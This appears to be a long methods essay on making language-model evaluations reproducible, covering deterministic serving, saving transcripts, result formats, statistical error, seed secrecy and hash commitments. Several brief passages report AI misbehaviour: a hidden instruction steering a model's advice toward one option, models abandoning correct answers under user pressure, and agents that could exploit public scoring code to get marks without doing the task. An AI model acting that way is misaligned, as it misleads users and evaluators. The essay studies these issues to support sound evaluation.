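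Every request in an evaluation usually needs a repeatable output, so LLM-42's main advantage applies only if the server is also doing other work. CoRun suits large tests that run hundreds of problems together, but it becomes less efficient near the end, when only a few long answers remain.

A server's deterministic mode may not work for every model. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' scores for possible next tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B and the same attention kernel, it matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the server had divided the prompt into pieces of different sizes. SGLang's mode also had mismatches with Gemma3-4B in every kind of test.

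A mismatch in the scores can change the text, but doesn't always. Qin and colleagues built their own server, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to verify that it is deterministic. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Evaluators who use another server can check their own model more simply by sending some of the test prompts alone and again under load, then comparing the outputs.

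Only people who control the server can use these remedies, which in practice means those who run open-weight models themselves. They can turn on SGLang's deterministic mode with one option when they start the server. At launch, the mode was limited to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and to one or two GPUs. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues could use it on four GPUs with a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

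For an exact rerun, an outsider also needs the server software version, the GPU type and count, and the numerical format. With Detent, they also need its chosen settings, because different settings can give different text.

### Hosted models

Evaluators who use a hosted model can't choose its kernels or control its batch size. Support for sampling seeds varies by provider, as MASEval's list showed, and even a correctly applied seed controls only the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching and numerical differences in a hosted service.

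A model name that includes a release date is more useful in an evaluation record than a general name, which the provider may later point to a newer model. But a dated name identifies at most the model's version. The provider can still move that version to different GPUs or update the server software, and either change can alter the model's answers.

After a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it unless the weights are available elsewhere. Evaluators who plan to repeat a test therefore need to check the retirement date before they choose a model. That date can be only weeks away, as it was for half of Sarkar's models.

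To help detect a change before then, evaluators can send a few prompts many times when they first run the test, and again later. Of the responses to Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 requests, 992 described Feynman's birthplace one way and eight described it another way. If the same test later gave an even split, ordinary variation in load would be unlikely to explain it. The cause could be new weights, hardware or software, and the outputs alone wouldn't show which.

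### Identical outputs or repeated runs

Some evaluators may not need identical outputs. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough computing power run the test several times with random sampling and report the average score, average answer length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for evaluators who can do only one run at temperature 0.

The main argument for repeated runs is that an exactly reproducible score can still be a lucky one. SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each gave the same GSM8K answers whether 64 problems or all 1,319 ran at once. But they use different kernels, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.63% with SGLang and 94.16% with Detent. The difference is small enough to be chance, and neither score is more correct. On AIME, system settings changed one model's score by at least six problems. A single deterministic run could have landed anywhere in that range, and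 rerunning it would have given the same score.

Averaging several runs reduces this dependence on the system. For the same model on AIME, Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs under each of six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. The standard deviation of the six averages was 1.7 points, and it fell to 0.4 when they averaged 64 runs. Averaging takes far more computing power than one deterministic run but gives a better estimate of how well the model does on those problems.

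Identical outputs matter more when an evaluator is studying particular answers. Suppose an evaluator edits a prompt and 20 of the 1,319 GSM8K answers change. A change in load could have the same effect on a standard server. If the server is deterministic and nothing else has changed, the edit must be responsible. An auditor can also use a deterministic server to check that a published transcript came from the stated model. For an open-weight model, the auditor needs the same weights, hardware, software and settings.

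Evaluators who run their own models can measure how much sampled answers vary and still make every run reproducible. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers to GSM8K problems at temperature 1 on Detent and reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches. An evaluator could therefore run a test with 16 published sampling seeds and report the average and the spread, and an outsider with the same system could reproduce every run. With hosted models, evaluators can measure the spread by repeating runs, but they have to save the outputs so that others can see exactly the same answers.

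## What stored outputs preserve and unsaved manual probes lose

Once a hosted model has changed or disappeared, outsiders can check only what the evaluators saved. For *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) saved enough for readers to regenerate every score, table and figure without calling a model.

A study examined whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions, a user insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also asked the model to predict that rate for each subject. They released the measured rates, the predictions, the settings and the comparison code. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

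Readers who prefer another measure can apply it to the same records. Blandfort and Pawar applied a rank correlation to them, and no method's average changed by more than 0.05. They also stored the sample sizes, so readers can estimate how noisy each rate is. For example, a rate of 30% measured from 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a perfect prediction of the true rate would often differ from the measured one.

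A reader can't check the marking from the rates alone. In some of the tests, another model decided whether a reply showed the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar list the rates and predictions among their released materials but not the full replies, which a reader would need to mark them again.

### Why the full reply matters

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy made impossible by a changed value or assumption. In one impossible problem, a disk spins faster than the speed at which it would burst. The models had to end each reply with a structured answer and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

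Three recent models failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still chose "solved". A program that read only the status would count all 12 as identical failures. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a record of the structured answers would not include it. AI raters and numerical checks produced these classifications, so a reader who wants a human expert's opinion needs the full text.

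Stored replies also let Yang and Wang test their own scoring without querying the models again. They accept a numerical answer if it falls within a set tolerance of the correct one, usually 1% to 5%. They rescored the replies with tolerances from one quarter to ten times the original. The models' ranking did not change between the original tolerance and five times that.

For each call, Yang and Wang recorded a hash of the prompt, the model's identifier, how long the call took and, where the software reported it, the harness version. These details mattered when a result changed. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a collection that started about a day after the first. The prompts, the model's reported name and the program file were the same. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results vary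 more than the three runs had shown.

They did not classify the new replies, so they don't know whether Opus 5 had noticed the flaws it failed to reject. They promised to release every reply after posting the preprint on 5 October 2026. Anyone with those replies could investigate the question even if Opus 5 were no longer available.

### What to save with each call

A useful transcript lets someone reconstruct what the model received, what it returned and how the evaluators marked it:

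| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every message, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), earlier turns and tool results | Seeing what the model was responding to |
| The model name in the request and in the response | Noticing when a general name led to a different version |
| Settings and available tools | Repeating the request |
| Start time and duration | Comparing a changed result with the provider's announcements |
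| The complete reply and the reason it ended | Telling a wrong answer from one that was cut short |
| The attempt number, with errors and retries | Counting the failures as well as the successes |
| The extracted answer, the mark and the scorer's version | Finding out whether the model or the scorer made a mistake |
| Everything a judge model or human rater saw and wrote | Checking the marking |

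A stored hash can be used to check a text but not to recover it. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) studies how a hidden instruction to promote one of two options affects a model's advice. The model received the instruction either directly or after two other stages had rewritten it. To print one of these instructions in full, Li rebuilt it from a stored template and checked it against a stored SHA-256 hash.

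Li's archive is incomplete for the last row of the table. To determine which option each of 1,000 replies recommended, Li used two labelling passes, which agreed on 933, and a third, which settled the other 67. The archive contains the labels and brief reasons, but for the first and third passes it lacks the names of any models used, the prompts and the settings. Li states that the requests for those two passes cannot be reconstructed. A script can reproduce the labels from the second pass, but it relies on a list of exceptions whose original context is also missing.

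The gap weakens the labels, but Li kept the replies, so other people can label them again. Without the replies, nobody could check the labels. Li recommends using human raters who don't know which version of the instruction the model received.

### A shared format for results

Evaluators store their results in many incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* identifies 31 and presents software that converts them to one. The project launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A similar project, OpenEval, organises its repository by test question and stores the models' responses with each one.

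In *Every Eval Ever*, each run has a main file with four blocks of information:

- who ran the evaluation and where the result came from
- which model they tested and how they reached it
- the settings
- the scores and how to read them, such as whether lower is better

The fifth block is an optional companion file with one line per problem, containing the prompt, reference answer, reply and score. For conversations and agents, it holds all messages in order, including tool calls.

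The format leaves many fields optional so that it can accept older results. For example, it requires a record's creation time but not the time the test ran. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that only 2% of records name the platform that served the model. Most of the results come from research papers, which rarely give this detail. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, the figure rises to only 27%, and the temperature appears in 23% of records.

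Where the companion file exists, it can explain why two scores differ. When the researchers reran parts of the HELM suite, they found that the Pythia model's official scores on a reasoning test were zero because the stored replies were empty. In the rerun, the model returned text and scored slightly above zero. Someone with only the official score would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task at all.

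The file also has a hash of each question and its reference answer, so an outsider can match problems even if two evaluators numbered them differently. On the HELM benchmark where the same recipe had selected different examples, none of the hashes matched.

Evaluators also need to save the quantities used to compute a score. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the number of tokens or words in it. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. Readers can compute either figure from L and both counts, but they can't compare "perplexity 5.47" with a per-word score if that is all they have.

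Converting logs to another format can lose information too. If the converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numerical score for a problem, it writes a zero and marks the answer wrong. A zero in the converted file may therefore mean that the score was missing, so evaluators should keep the original logs.

Nobody can silently overwrite a record once the repository has accepted it. LLaMA 65B, for example, has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because evaluators used different harnesses. The repository keeps both, and readers can see from the records why they differ.

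### What a manual probe leaves behind

Suppose someone types the pencil problem from seed 7 into a chat app. The correct answer is 79, but the model replies 88, the number of pencils before subtracting the broken ones. The person later tells colleagues that the model ignores broken pencils, but saves nothing. Some of what happened may still be recoverable:

| Part of the probe | Can someone recover it later? |
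|---|---|
| Exact wording | Yes, if the app still has the conversation |
| Earlier turns | Yes, from the same conversation, though a screenshot may leave them out |
| Hidden system prompt | Usually only the company can, although some companies publish theirs |
| What the app remembered about the user | Rarely, because the app keeps updating it |
| Tools | Partly, if the conversation shows searches or code |
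| Model version | The date narrows it down, but only the company can confirm it |
| Number of attempts | Only from memory, unless the app kept every attempt |
| The person's reading of the reply | Others can check it only if the reply survives |

Someone who doesn't save a manual probe may remember that the model tried to solve an impossible problem, but will probably forget details of the prompt that can change the result. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 12.

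Text that the user never sees can also affect what a model recommends. In the main part of Li's study, when the model received the hidden instruction directly, it recommended the favoured option in 14.8% of replies and the other option in 30.4%. When other stages had rewritten the instruction, the figures were 26.0% and 6.4%. A user who saw only the final reply would not have known that the instruction existed or which version the model had received.

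Someone who didn't save the outputs of a manual probe might instead ask the model how often it makes such mistakes. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the answer would reveal little about that particular model. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about capable AI agents in general.

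Researchers can also save and publish manual probes. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, and printed many of the prompts and replies. They acknowledged that their approach was informal and subjective.

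Readers can still judge those replies for themselves. But the public never had access to the version of GPT-4 that Bubeck and colleagues tested. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, so readers who tried the same prompts were testing a different model. For most of the examples, readers also didn't know how many other attempts the researchers had made.

### What one success can show

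Suppose a model ignores the broken pencils 2% of the time. The chance that someone sees this at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

so a person who tried 50 times would probably have a failure to report. A model that failed half the time would produce the same story. If the person remembers the exchange correctly, it shows that the model can make this mistake but says little about how often.

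The number of tries would help readers estimate how often the mistake occurs. A 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 2.5% to 100% if the mistake happened in the only try, and from 0.05% to 10.6% if it happened once in 50 tries.

The attempts may also be spread across many people. If a mistake occurs on average once in 1,000 replies and 1,000 people each try the prompt once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees it. That person may post a screenshot, while people who saw nothing unusual have no reason to post theirs.

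Evaluators can make a similar selection from stored runs. Yang and Wang ran GPT-6-Sol three times on 25 valid problems. It solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time, so its score would be 96% if they counted its best attempt at each problem and 64% if they required all three attempts to be correct. To avoid choosing among attempts, they counted the first reply they could score. They retried calls that failed in transmission but counted timeouts as failures.

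Selecting an example does no harm if the author discloses the selection. Li prints a complete exchange in which the model recommended against the favoured option when given the instruction directly, but recommended it when given the rewritten version. Li says he or she chose this pair because the replies disagreed, and doesn't use it to estimate how often that happens. If the two replies were independent, about 8% of pairs would look like this, based on the percentages in Li's study.

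Another of Li's examples, about two fictional insurance plans called Aster and Boreal, is closer to an unsaved probe. Li kept the input and recorded which plan each final reply favoured, but did not keep the messages between the stages, so the diagram in the paper shows only what those messages might have contained. Li therefore left this case out of the results.

When later attempts fail to reproduce a behaviour, they can still put an upper bound on how often it occurs. If its rate is p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n. After 50 tries without the behaviour, its rate is probably below about 6%, so it could still be 2%. Lowering the bound to 2% takes about 150 tries without seeing it.

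That limit applies only to the model and conditions of the new test. If the company has updated the model or its system prompt since the original probe, 150 clean replies today don't show that the first person was mistaken. Testing a claim about pencil problems in general also requires many different problems, because sending one problem 150 times only measures how the model handles that one.

### Unsaved, withheld and expired evidence

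Evidence is unsaved if nobody recorded it, withheld if someone has it but doesn't share it, and expired if the record survives but the model or website behind it is gone. Outsiders can rescore saved replies from a retired model, and an auditor may be able to inspect a withheld file, but nobody can rescore or inspect evidence that was never saved.

There are good reasons to withhold transcripts. People put medical details, employers' documents and other people's names into chats, and removing the names may not hide anyone's identity. If a model gave working instructions for an attack, publishing the transcript would publish the instructions too.

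Public test questions can also end up in training data, so Yang and Wang are keeping a private set of problems generated from new seeds. They plan to mark each released file with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps others detect whether a model has trained on the file.

Cost is a weaker reason not to save outputs, at least for text. A thousand replies of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 megabytes. Checking them for private or dangerous material is the larger expense, taking about 17 hours at one minute each. But rerunning evaluations can be far more expensive. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the *Every Eval Ever* repository would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

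Evaluators who release only the marks, without the replies, let readers recompute the score but not check the marking. Evaluators who can't publish every transcript can release most of them and say how many are missing, so that readers can work out how much the rest could change the score. For example, if they release 480 of 500 transcripts and 336 of those contain correct answers, the full score must be between 67.2% (if the other 20 are all wrong) and 71.2% (if they are all correct).

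Readers may be unable to tell a withheld transcript from one that never existed. To prevent this doubt, evaluators can publish a hash of the file with their report, as Gull and colleagues did for their private seed, so that an auditor can later check the file against it. If the text is short enough to guess, they should add random characters before hashing it.

### Turning a probe into a test

Manual probes are a good way to find problems that nobody thought to test for. A person can follow up on a strange reply or change the question at once, while a script runs only what its author planned. After a probe in which a model invented a tool call and gave no answer, Yang and Wang added a sentence to their prompts with an instruction to work without tools.

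The researchers also used small trials to choose most of their problem types, keeping those on which Sonnet 5 often failed. They then generated new problems from separate seeds for the evaluation. They acknowledge that this selection affects comparisons with Sonnet 5. When their first nine pairs proved too few to compare models, they wrote an analysis plan and created 21 more. Their main tests of whether newer models rejected more impossible problems used only the new pairs, so they didn't count the results that had suggested the comparison as confirmation.

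The person with the pencil problem could do the same:

1. Save the original conversation and write down a claim that a test could contradict, such as "The model ignores the broken pencils in more than 10% of problems."
2. Decide how to score the replies. In the original problem, 88 would count as ignoring the broken pencils, while 78 would be a different mistake.
3. Add a version of each problem without broken pencils. If the model also gets those wrong, it may be struggling with the multiplication.
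4. Generate new problems from a new seed and leave out the one that prompted the claim. The toy generator has only 12 different problems, so this needs a generator with a longer sequence.
5. Fix the number of problems and attempts before starting, and save every reply.

A script normally sends requests through an API, which leaves out the chat app's system prompt and its memory of the user. A mistake that doesn't appear in the script's results may therefore still occur in the app. To test the app, a person can type each problem by hand in a new conversation with memory turned off and record every result. This is slower than running a script, but it shows how often the mistake occurs in the app.

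### Four claims in one report

Suppose a lab publishes a report with four claims about two fictional models, Heron 1 and Heron 2. Heron 2 has downloadable weights. The lab offered Heron 1 only through its own service and has since retired that model.

- **Seeded score:** Heron 2 solved 407 of 500 generated pencil problems, or 81.4%. The lab published the generator, seed, harness and transcripts.
- **Judge-graded score:** A hosted judge model rated 144 of Heron 2's 200 explanations as clear, or 72%. The lab published the questions, the explanations, and the judge's prompts and verdicts.
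- **Score of a retired model:** Heron 1 solved 320 of the same 500 pencil problems, or 64%. The lab published the transcripts.
- **Unsaved probe:** A tester found that Heron 2 "usually notices impossible problems". Nobody saved the conversations.

| Claim | Rescore the stored replies | Run the model again | Try new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded score | Yes, exactly | Yes, though identical text may require the same hardware and server software | Yes, with a new seed |
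| Judge-graded score | Yes, exactly from the stored verdicts, but a new round of judging may differ | Yes, but the judge may have changed | Yes, with the same risk |
| Score of a retired model | Yes, exactly | No | No |
| Unsaved probe | No | No, because nobody knows the exact conversations | Yes, but as a new test of the general claim |

Outsiders can check the score of Heron 1, which only the lab can run, more thoroughly than the tester's claim about Heron 2, even though anyone can download Heron 2. If an outsider finds that the scorer rejects answers such as "79 pencils", they can use the stored outputs to correct both models' scores and see whether Heron 2 is still ahead.

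To test the tester's claim, an outsider could present Heron 2 with pairs of valid and impossible problems, as Yang and Wang did. If the model rejected only 12 of 30 impossible problems, the tester's "usually" would be wrong for those problems and that prompt. The tester might reply that the original problems were easier or that the original prompt had asked the model to look for flaws, but neither person could check either explanation.

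## How closely a rerun should agree, and when to use new seeds

A rerun can give a different score without contradicting the original. The expected difference depends on whether the model answers the same problems or new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Only prediction noise affects a rerun on the same problems, but both affect a rerun with new seeds.

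### Two runs of 400 problems

Suppose a model solves 70% of 400 generated problems, and an outsider then tests it on 400 new ones, drawn independently from the same generator. Each answer gets a mark of 1 or 0. If the model has a chance p of solving a randomly drawn problem, the variance of one mark is p(1 − p), or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging 400 independent marks divides the variance by 400. The square root of the result is the standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true rate:

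SE = √(0.21 / 400) ≈ 0.0229, or 2.29 points

The outsider's score has the same standard error. When two scores are independent, their squared errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.29² + 2.29²) ≈ 3.24 points. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends these standard formulas for AI evaluations. A rerun score of 65% would therefore be unremarkable, but 62% would need an explanation, because chance produces a gap that large in little more than 1% of reruns.

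If the outsider uses the original 400 problems, the expected difference between the two scores depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose it always solves 240 of them (60%), never solves 80 (20%) and solves the other 80 half the time. It still averages 280 correct answers, or 70%, but only the last 80 problems can change the score. Each of those 80 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of correct answers has a variance of 80 × 0.25 = 20. The standard deviation is √20 ≈ 4.47 problems, or 1.12 points. About 95% of the time, two runs will differ by no more than 1.96 × √2 × 1.12 ≈ 3.1 points.

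The two results are consistent. Of the 0.21 variance, 0.05 (20 divided by 400) comes from the model's changing answers and 0.16 comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Reusing the same problems removes the 0.16.

Nobody can calculate the 3.1-point figure from the score alone. A model that always solved the same 280 problems would score exactly 70% every time, while a model with a 70% chance of solving each problem could get scores 6.4 points apart on two runs of the same problems. To tell outsiders how closely a rerun should agree, evaluators have to run the same problems several times and publish each result.

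Setting the temperature to 0 on a deterministic server would make the reruns agree exactly, but it wouldn't make the score a better guide to other problems. The model would get each of the 80 uncertain problems always right or always wrong. If they split evenly, the score would still be 70%, and a new set of problems could move it by 6.4 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, partly because it can shift the average score.

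Asking for four answers to each problem instead of one reduces the standard error in the example only slightly, from 2.29 to 2.08 points, and asking for more can't reduce it below 2.00. Using the same 1,600 answers on 1,600 different problems would reduce it to 1.15.

Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models on the same problems. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data noise cancels, and Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of what remains. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores which questions each one solved. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. A comparison of two models should therefore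 use the same seeds for both.

### The agreement to expect from each kind of rerun

| Rerun | What can change the score | Expected difference in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with the same rule | Nothing | None |
| Same problems on the same deterministic system | Nothing | None |
| Same problems with ordinary sampling | The model's answers | Up to about 3.1 points |
| New instances of the same templates | The answers and the values in the problems | Between 3.1 and 6.4 points |
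| New, independent problems | The answers and the problems | Up to about 6.4 points |
| Independent rebuild | All of these, plus the generator, prompts and scoring | 6.4 points from chance, plus the effect of any differences in design |

"Up to" means in 95% of reruns, so someone who reruns 20 correct scores should expect about one to fall outside the range. If a judge model marks the answers, a new round of judging adds its own variation. Evaluators can use software for the calculations, such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes such errors from a table of results for each question.

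### More templates or more seeds

The figure of 6.4 points assumes that the problems are independent, but instances of one template resemble each other. A model that can solve one pencil problem can probably solve the next. For K templates with n instances each, the standard error is given by

SE² = (variance between templates) / K + (variance within templates) / (Kn)

The variance between templates measures how much the model's success rate differs from one template to another. The variance within templates comes from differences between instances of one template and changes in the model's answers. Drawing more instances reduces only the second term, while writing more templates reduces both.

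*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms. Native speakers adapted the 100 grade-school templates from GSM-Symbolic for 15 languages, changing currencies and units as well as words. Every model answered 20 instances of each template, or 2,000 questions per language. The standard error of a model's score in one language was 2.29 points, the same as for 400 independent problems at 70% accuracy. Treating the 2,000 questions as independent would have given a standard error of about 1 point.

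The differences between templates made up 93% of the squared error. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of extra instances would reduce the standard error by at most another 3.4%, and that halving it would take about 400 templates. Their figures imply roughly these standard errors for other designs:

| Templates | Instances of each | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
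| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 1.1 points |

Spreading the same 2,000 questions across 400 templates instead of 100 would give a much more precise score. But writing 300 more templates takes far more work than changing a seed, and some purposes don't need them. Ten templates ranked the models in nearly the same order as all 100 did, with a correlation of 0.96. The models varied widely in size, which made them easier to rank than close competitors would be.

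If you repeat this test with a new seed, the two scores will agree much more closely than you would expect from the standard error. Both runs use the same 100 templates, so the differences between templates cancel. Only the remaining 7% of the squared error can make the scores differ, and the expected difference is up to about 1.7 points. With 100 new templates of the same kind, the difference could reach 6.4 points. Close agreement across seeds shows that the result didn't depend on which numbers the generator drew, but the score could still change with other templates.

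The same problem affects tests written by people. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions that share a passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Variation on small and large tests

On a small test, prediction noise alone can hide an improvement or create a false one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 sampling seeds each. Their tests included two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME had 30 problems and AMC had 40, so one problem was worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

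They give the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range of scores rather than a standard deviation, because a score on 30 independently answered problems has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their main results table, most standard deviations for AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points.

Even these are large enough to mislead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so two single runs could differ by about 13 points, or four problems. Developers who trained this model further to make the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They recommend at least ten sampling seeds for small tests, which would reduce the expected difference between two averages to about 4 points.

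Running ten sampling seeds still tests the model on the same 30 problems. FastCuRL, another model trained from the same base, beat that base model by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.7 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the older test. But the two gains differ by 2.9 points, less than one problem is worth, so the choice of problems could easily explain the difference.

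Scores on a large generated test should vary much less. BeyondBench (Srivastava et al.) reports the mean and standard deviation of a three-fold evaluation. Qwen3 0.6B averaged 28.2% with a standard deviation of 3.9, and GPT-5 averaged 83.6% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Random variation in the problems can't account for these figures. Qwen3 answered 1,000 problems on each of the 29 easy tasks. Chance would give a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the reported value is 4.2. GPT-5 had a tenth as many problems, so chance would have made its scores vary more than Qwen3's, but they varied less. Something besides the problems probably differed between the folds, and anyone who wants to reproduce the spread needs to know what it was.

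### Choosing between the old seed and a new one

The original seed is right for checking a published score, because any difference beyond prediction noise points to the model, the harness or the system it ran on. It also lets evaluators compare the original model with a newer one problem by problem. A new seed is better for testing whether the score depended on the original problems. Evaluators who adjusted their prompts using the results from one seed also need a new seed for the final score, because they may have fitted the prompts to those problems.

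Running both seeds on the same day can help explain a lower score when either run alone could not. Suppose the original score was 70%. If the model gets about 60% on both the old and new problems, the model or the system has probably changed. If it still gets 70% on the old problems but only 60% on the new ones, the old problems were probably easier, or the model had seen them in training.

### Public seeds and private seeds

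A published seed lets outsiders regenerate the test, but it also lets developers train on it. They may do so unintentionally if copies of the problems end up in text collected from the web. Publishing the scoring code may also let agents exploit it to get marks without doing the task.

Some builders publish some seeds and keep the rest private. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents work together in separate roles, publishes seeds 0 to 2 and keeps others for its leaderboard. Outsiders can run the whole evaluation on the public seeds, but developers can't prepare for the exact problems behind the official scores. If the generator is public, a developer could train on every problem from seeds 0 to 10,000, so the private seeds have to be hard to guess.

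*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) keeps its test cases secret but publishes the code that generates them, so outsiders can inspect how they are made. The generator takes a public case about an electricity network and redraws its numbers from a private seed. It keeps the new case only if a reference solver can still solve it and no small change to the solution scores higher. The operators publish only summaries of the results on these hidden cases, because an agent's solution would give away the answer. Outsiders therefore can't rescore individual solutions while the seed is private.

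Timing can resolve part of this conflict, because a seed has to stay private only until the evaluators have tested the models they want to compare. They can then publish the seed and transcripts, and draw a new seed for the next round. But scores from different rounds then come from different problems, which adds data noise to every comparison between rounds. Testing the older models again on the new problems would remove this noise, but some may have been retired.

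Testing a hosted model also sends the private problems to its provider. If the provider keeps the requests and trains on them, the private seed gradually becomes less useful.

### Comparing the two to find leakage

Evaluators can also use the split to look for leakage, since a model that has trained on the public problems should do better on them than on private ones from the same generator. PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 framework for testing agents on scientific data analysis, is running a long experiment of this kind. In one of its tasks, the agent estimates the expansion rate of a simulated universe from made-up observations of galaxies. The generator draws a new expansion rate each time, so the agent can't rely on the published value for the real universe. A judge model marks each step against criteria that the generator fills in with the correct numbers.

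The developer proposes reporting every result with the commit hash, seeds, difficulty level, model version and judge's name. The first results, from the end of May 2026, used commit c7791b7, the hard setting and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the main judge. Four models each attempted four tasks with four public seeds (10 to 13) and four private ones. The developer then published the public problems and their answers as ordinary files so that future models would be more likely to train on them.

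The first run can't detect leakage from this publication, because the four models already existed. It shows how far apart the two sets of scores are before any leakage. Evaluators can then compare a later model's gap with these four baseline gaps, in case the public seeds happened to produce easier problems.

The baseline is imprecise because each set's roughly 1,900 criteria per model came from only 16 problems, and an early mistake in an analysis can cause failures on several later criteria. If scores on different instances of the same task had a standard deviation of 20 points, the two sets could differ on that task by about 14 points by chance. With 100 seeds per task instead of four, this would fall to about 3 points.

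In a pilot run on one seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% when the agent could take up to 10 turns and 65% when it could take up to 15. Extra turns should rarely hurt, so noise may explain much of the difference.

The developer planned to repeat the comparison about a year after the first run, once models could have trained on the published files. Even with more seeds, finding no gap would be hard to interpret. If the problems are independent and a model scores about 70%, evaluators need about 1,300 problems in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. A model may also have trained on the public problems without memorising them. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) trained small models on test questions from GSM8K, then tried to detect the contamination by measuring how similar their repeated answers were. With light training, this method did no better than guessing, although methods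 that used the models' token probabilities found the contamination.

Later training can further hide evidence of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gave a contaminated model extra reinforcement learning. After 156 steps, three detection methods averaged 47% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. They had done little better before the extra training, so their failure to find contamination would have been weak evidence that the model was clean, before or after it.

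### Proving that a secret seed stayed the same

A published hash, like the one that Gull and colleagues released for ENGTRACE, can show that the evaluators didn't replace a private seed after seeing the results. The order of the steps matters:

1. The evaluators draw a long random seed and generate the test.
2. They publish the SHA-256 hash of the seed, with a date that others can confirm.
3. They test the models and publish the scores.
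4. They publish the seed. Anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the hash from step 2.

Cryptographers call such a published value a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, which means that nobody can learn the seed from it, and binding, which means that the evaluators can't find a second seed that matches it. A SHA-256 hash is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. To be hiding, it also needs a seed that is too long to guess, or a shorter one combined with random characters, called a salt, that the evaluators reveal later with the seed.

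*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses this method for predictions about research. It adds a 16-byte salt to each of its most detailed predictions and records the hashes through OpenTimestamps, which anchors them in the Bitcoin blockchain, so the date doesn't depend on the authors' own clocks.

The hash of a seed doesn't commit the evaluators to a generator. They could keep the seed and change a template, which would change the test. Gull and colleagues closed this gap by also publishing a hash of every instance.

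Neither hash shows that the evaluators chose the seed fairly. Before publishing anything, they could try 20 seeds on their own model and keep the one with the highest score. With 400 independent problems and a true success rate of 70%, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 74%. Every later check would still succeed, because the evaluators would have used the seed they committed to.

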